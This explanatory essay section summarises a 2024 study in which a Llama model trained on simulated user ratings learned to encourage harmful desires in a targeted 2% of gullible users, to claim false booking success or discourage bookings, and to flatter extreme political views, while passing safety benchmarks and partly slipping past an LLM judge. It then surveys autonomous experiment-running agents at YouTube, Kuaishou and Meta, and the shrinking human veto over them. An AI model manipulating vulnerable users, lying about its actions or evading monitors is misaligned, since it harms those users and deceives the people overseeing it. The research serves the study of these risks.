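An earlier experiment had isolated the effect of user ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users. In most cases the same Llama model also played the users. In every round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version, labelled especially good and bad ones according to the simulated ratings, trained on the labels and started again. They used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

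| Situation | Turns | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a chatbot therapist about a harmful desire | 1 | to encourage it, when the user would reward that |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | 2 | to claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| A user is unsure about trying something harmful | 2 | to leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
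| A user asks a political question | 1 | to agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The one-turn cases are contextual bandits, so the model could learn it from immediate rewards alone. When the model advises on harmful actions, however, the simulated user acts on the advice, enjoys the result and then gives a better rating, so the learner rewarded the model for its effect on what the user did next. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic because it assumes that harmful choices lead to good experiences.

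The researchers then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful responses could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and encourage their harmful desires, while treating the other 98% properly. It did this even when it was not told outright that these users were gullible.

A contextual bandit is designed to find the highest-reward action for each kind of visitor. Suppose that 2% of users are gameable, and that proper advice gets a good rating from 70% of ordinary users and 30% of gameable ones, while harmful advice gets a good rating from 20% of ordinary users and 90% of gameable ones. Giving everybody proper advice gets good ratings from 69.2% of users, and giving everybody harmful advice gets them from 21.4%. A model that gives harmful advice only to the gameable users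 gets them from 70.4%. In an A/B test, this would look like a modest relative improvement of 1.7% over giving everybody proper advice.

Standard safety tests missed much of the change. With 2% of users gameable, the trained model's scores on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from those of the original. Two remedies also had mixed results:

- *Safety data.* Adding examples from safety datasets, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice in therapy. It did improve benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was.
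- *A second model as judge.* GPT-4o-mini removed conversations that it considered harmful before training. This often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about success and learned to steer people away from booking, which the judge found harder to recognize.

The results show what this kind of training can do when some ratings reward harm, but not how many real people give such ratings. The researchers found similar behaviour in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly compared with conversations of one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

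### Agents that run the experiments

Three recommender companies have published accounts of language models that do much of the staff's work on live products.

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a YouTube system that splits the work of improving a recommender between two agents built on Google's Gemini models. An "offline" agent proposes changes to the recommender, writes the code, trains new versions and scores them on past data. An "online" agent ranks the candidates once a day, moves the best into live A/B tests and ends tests that no longer look promising. Both agents read a journal of earlier experiments. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics.

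The agents can rewrite the reward the recommender learns from, which neither the Yahoo nor the MSN program could do. The offline agent searches user logs for signals of engagement, edits the reward formula and checks how well the new model's predictions correlate with behaviour such as long viewing. In one case it multiplied the existing reward by a new factor indicating whether a user is actively engaging with the site. In the live test, the main metric rose by 0.05% for YouTube as a whole and by 0.17% for the part of the site where the test ran. People still choose the business metrics used to judge whether a new reward is better.

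These gains are small, but on average the agents' improvements beat 64% of the team's manual launches over six months on the YouTube-wide metric, and 73% on the local one. The agents run on the order of 100 experiments a week, while engineers run between one and ten. One reason to expect that A/B tests will rarely select versions that change users was that product teams compare few versions, and the agents' faster pace weakens that reason. Wang and colleagues did not test whether YouTube's agents have selected any such version, so this is unknown.

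Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has automated a similar cycle. *AgentX* (2026) follows 374 ideas from its agents over three weeks:

$$374 \text{ ideas} \rightarrow 106 \text{ approved} \rightarrow 100 \text{ tested live} \rightarrow 10 \text{ fit to launch}$$

Most of the rejected ideas failed for practical reasons; in 65% of cases, another experiment was already using the setting that the agent wanted to change. The agents' ideas were about half as likely to launch as engineers' ideas (2.7% against 5.1%), but each agent "worker" ran 12 experiments at a time, compared with 1.5 for an engineer. The ten successes raised time spent in the app by a cumulative 0.561% and brought in more than 100 million yuan a year.

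Some of those ten successes may be false positives. With the usual 5% threshold and 80% power, the formula of Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer implies that about 23% of winners are false when one test in ten wins, which would be about two of the ten. Kuaishou also required a minimum effect size, which should lower that share, but the cumulative gain is still subject to the winner's curse.

People at Kuaishou approve ideas before the agents write code, and they review tests that damage guardrail metrics. The system blocks changes that cause severe damage, but an exception review can let a change through if the damage is moderate and the benefit is large. This is looser than Spotify's rule that no metric may show a regression, and it makes the reviewers' judgment more important while the number of experiments is growing.

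*AgentX* also describes an outer loop that improves the agents. One language model reads records of past work to find weaknesses, another edits an agent's instructions, and the system keeps the edit only if the agent scores better on the same set of tasks. In five rounds, the idea-proposing agent's score rose from 75% to 98%. A language model assigns this score, so it is a proxy for the quality of the ideas, and the launch rate is better evidence.

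Meta's system has the fewest human steps but also the narrowest choice of actions. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model controls settings such as how many candidate videos each source may contribute. Every three days, the model reads the latest figures and a memory of its last three cycles, then proposes new settings. A separate program adjusts any proposal that would exceed the computing budget, and the system applies the result to the live recommender. A person supervises but does not approve each change. The model's prompt includes instructions to choose only from the permitted adjustments and to "not invent actions".

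Azhar and colleagues state the aim as

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_t \bigl[J_t(s_t^*) - J_t(s_t)\bigr],$$

where $J_t(s)$ is the engagement that settings $s$ produce in cycle $t$, $s_t$ is the system's choice, and $s_t^*$ is the best choice within the budget. This is regret, as for a news bandit. It also involves a similar assumption, because $J_t$ can drift but the formula has no term for the effect of earlier settings on later engagement.

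The system's first proposal for a video service slightly raised viewing time but did not significantly change the number of viewing sessions. Its second shifted the budget too far and had no significant effect. After several more cycles with those results in memory, it found settings that raised sessions by 0.16% and total viewing time by 0.15%, at no extra serving cost. The language model's weights never changed, so everything it learned was in the text it received.

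### OpenAI and Statsig

OpenAI has bought Statsig, whose A/B testing platform it already used. It announced the acquisition in *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025), along with plans for Statsig's founder to lead product engineering for ChatGPT and for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. MarTech's *Amplitude and Statsig deal raises questions for customers* puts the price at $1.1 billion.

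In May 2026 the analytics company Amplitude took over Statsig's brand and customers, as its chief executive, Skates, explains in *Amplitude and Statsig Partnership*. Statsig's original team stayed at OpenAI, which also kept the platform for internal use, according to Barchart's *5 Revealing Analyst Questions From Amplitude’s Q1 Earnings Call*.

Codex can now operate Statsig's testing platform through a plug-in listed by OpenAI. People can create an experiment from a chat, or expand one to half of all users with a single sentence, but a person still gives the instruction. OpenAI's purchase of Statsig puts the testing tools and a coding agent that can use them in the same company, though it does not show that agents choose or judge OpenAI's own experiments.

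### Which limits remain

The simple loops had a fixed set of actions, a short horizon, proposals from people, and a human veto, and no development removes all four of these limits.

| Development | Fixed actions | Short horizon | Human proposals | Human veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's live updates | removed | mostly kept; Composer gets feedback within about an hour | kept; engineers design the reward | automatic tests before each Composer release |
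| GPT-4o update | removed | kept | kept | kept, but OpenAI set aside its testers' doubts |
| YouTube's agents | removed; agents write code and rewards | longer; the recommender estimates long-term value | mostly removed | kept at the final review |
| Kuaishou's agents | removed within permitted code | limited by the length of a test | mostly removed | kept for ideas and exceptions |
| Meta's system | kept | three-day cycles, nine days of memory | removed within the permitted settings | reduced to supervision |

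By Kenton and colleagues' definition, a bandit loop was already an agent, and the loops at Cursor and Meta are agents for the same reason. But a language model can adapt even when its weights are frozen. MSN's frozen policy could not respond when readers' interests changed, whereas Meta's language model can respond to changes because its next prompt includes the results of its last settings. Checking only its weights would therefore wrongly suggest that it had stopped learning.

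Under Butlin's account, training on one rating per response is still not enough for agency, because the model does not learn from what the response leads to. Training on longer conversations can meet this requirement. In Williams and colleagues' experiment with harmful advice, the model learned to influence what users did because this improved their later ratings. YouTube's recommender also learns from long-term value, so it met Butlin's requirement before any language model began to edit it.

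A language model can write out a plan and follow it, so using one also removes a protection that LinUCB's simplicity provided. When Williams and colleagues had their trained model reason in a hidden scratchpad, it sometimes wrote that it should manipulate a user, usually for the user's supposed benefit. They caution that such text may not reflect how the model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence of intent.

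The platform loop changes most. It scored high on Dung's dimensions of agency because of its staff, and software now does some of the work that earned those scores. If everyone at Bing had left, its platform would have stopped proposing changes. Without staff, YouTube's agents could still propose and test variations on the research ideas they already had, though nobody would review the results for launch. Meta's system would still change the live recommender every three days, within its permitted settings and budget.
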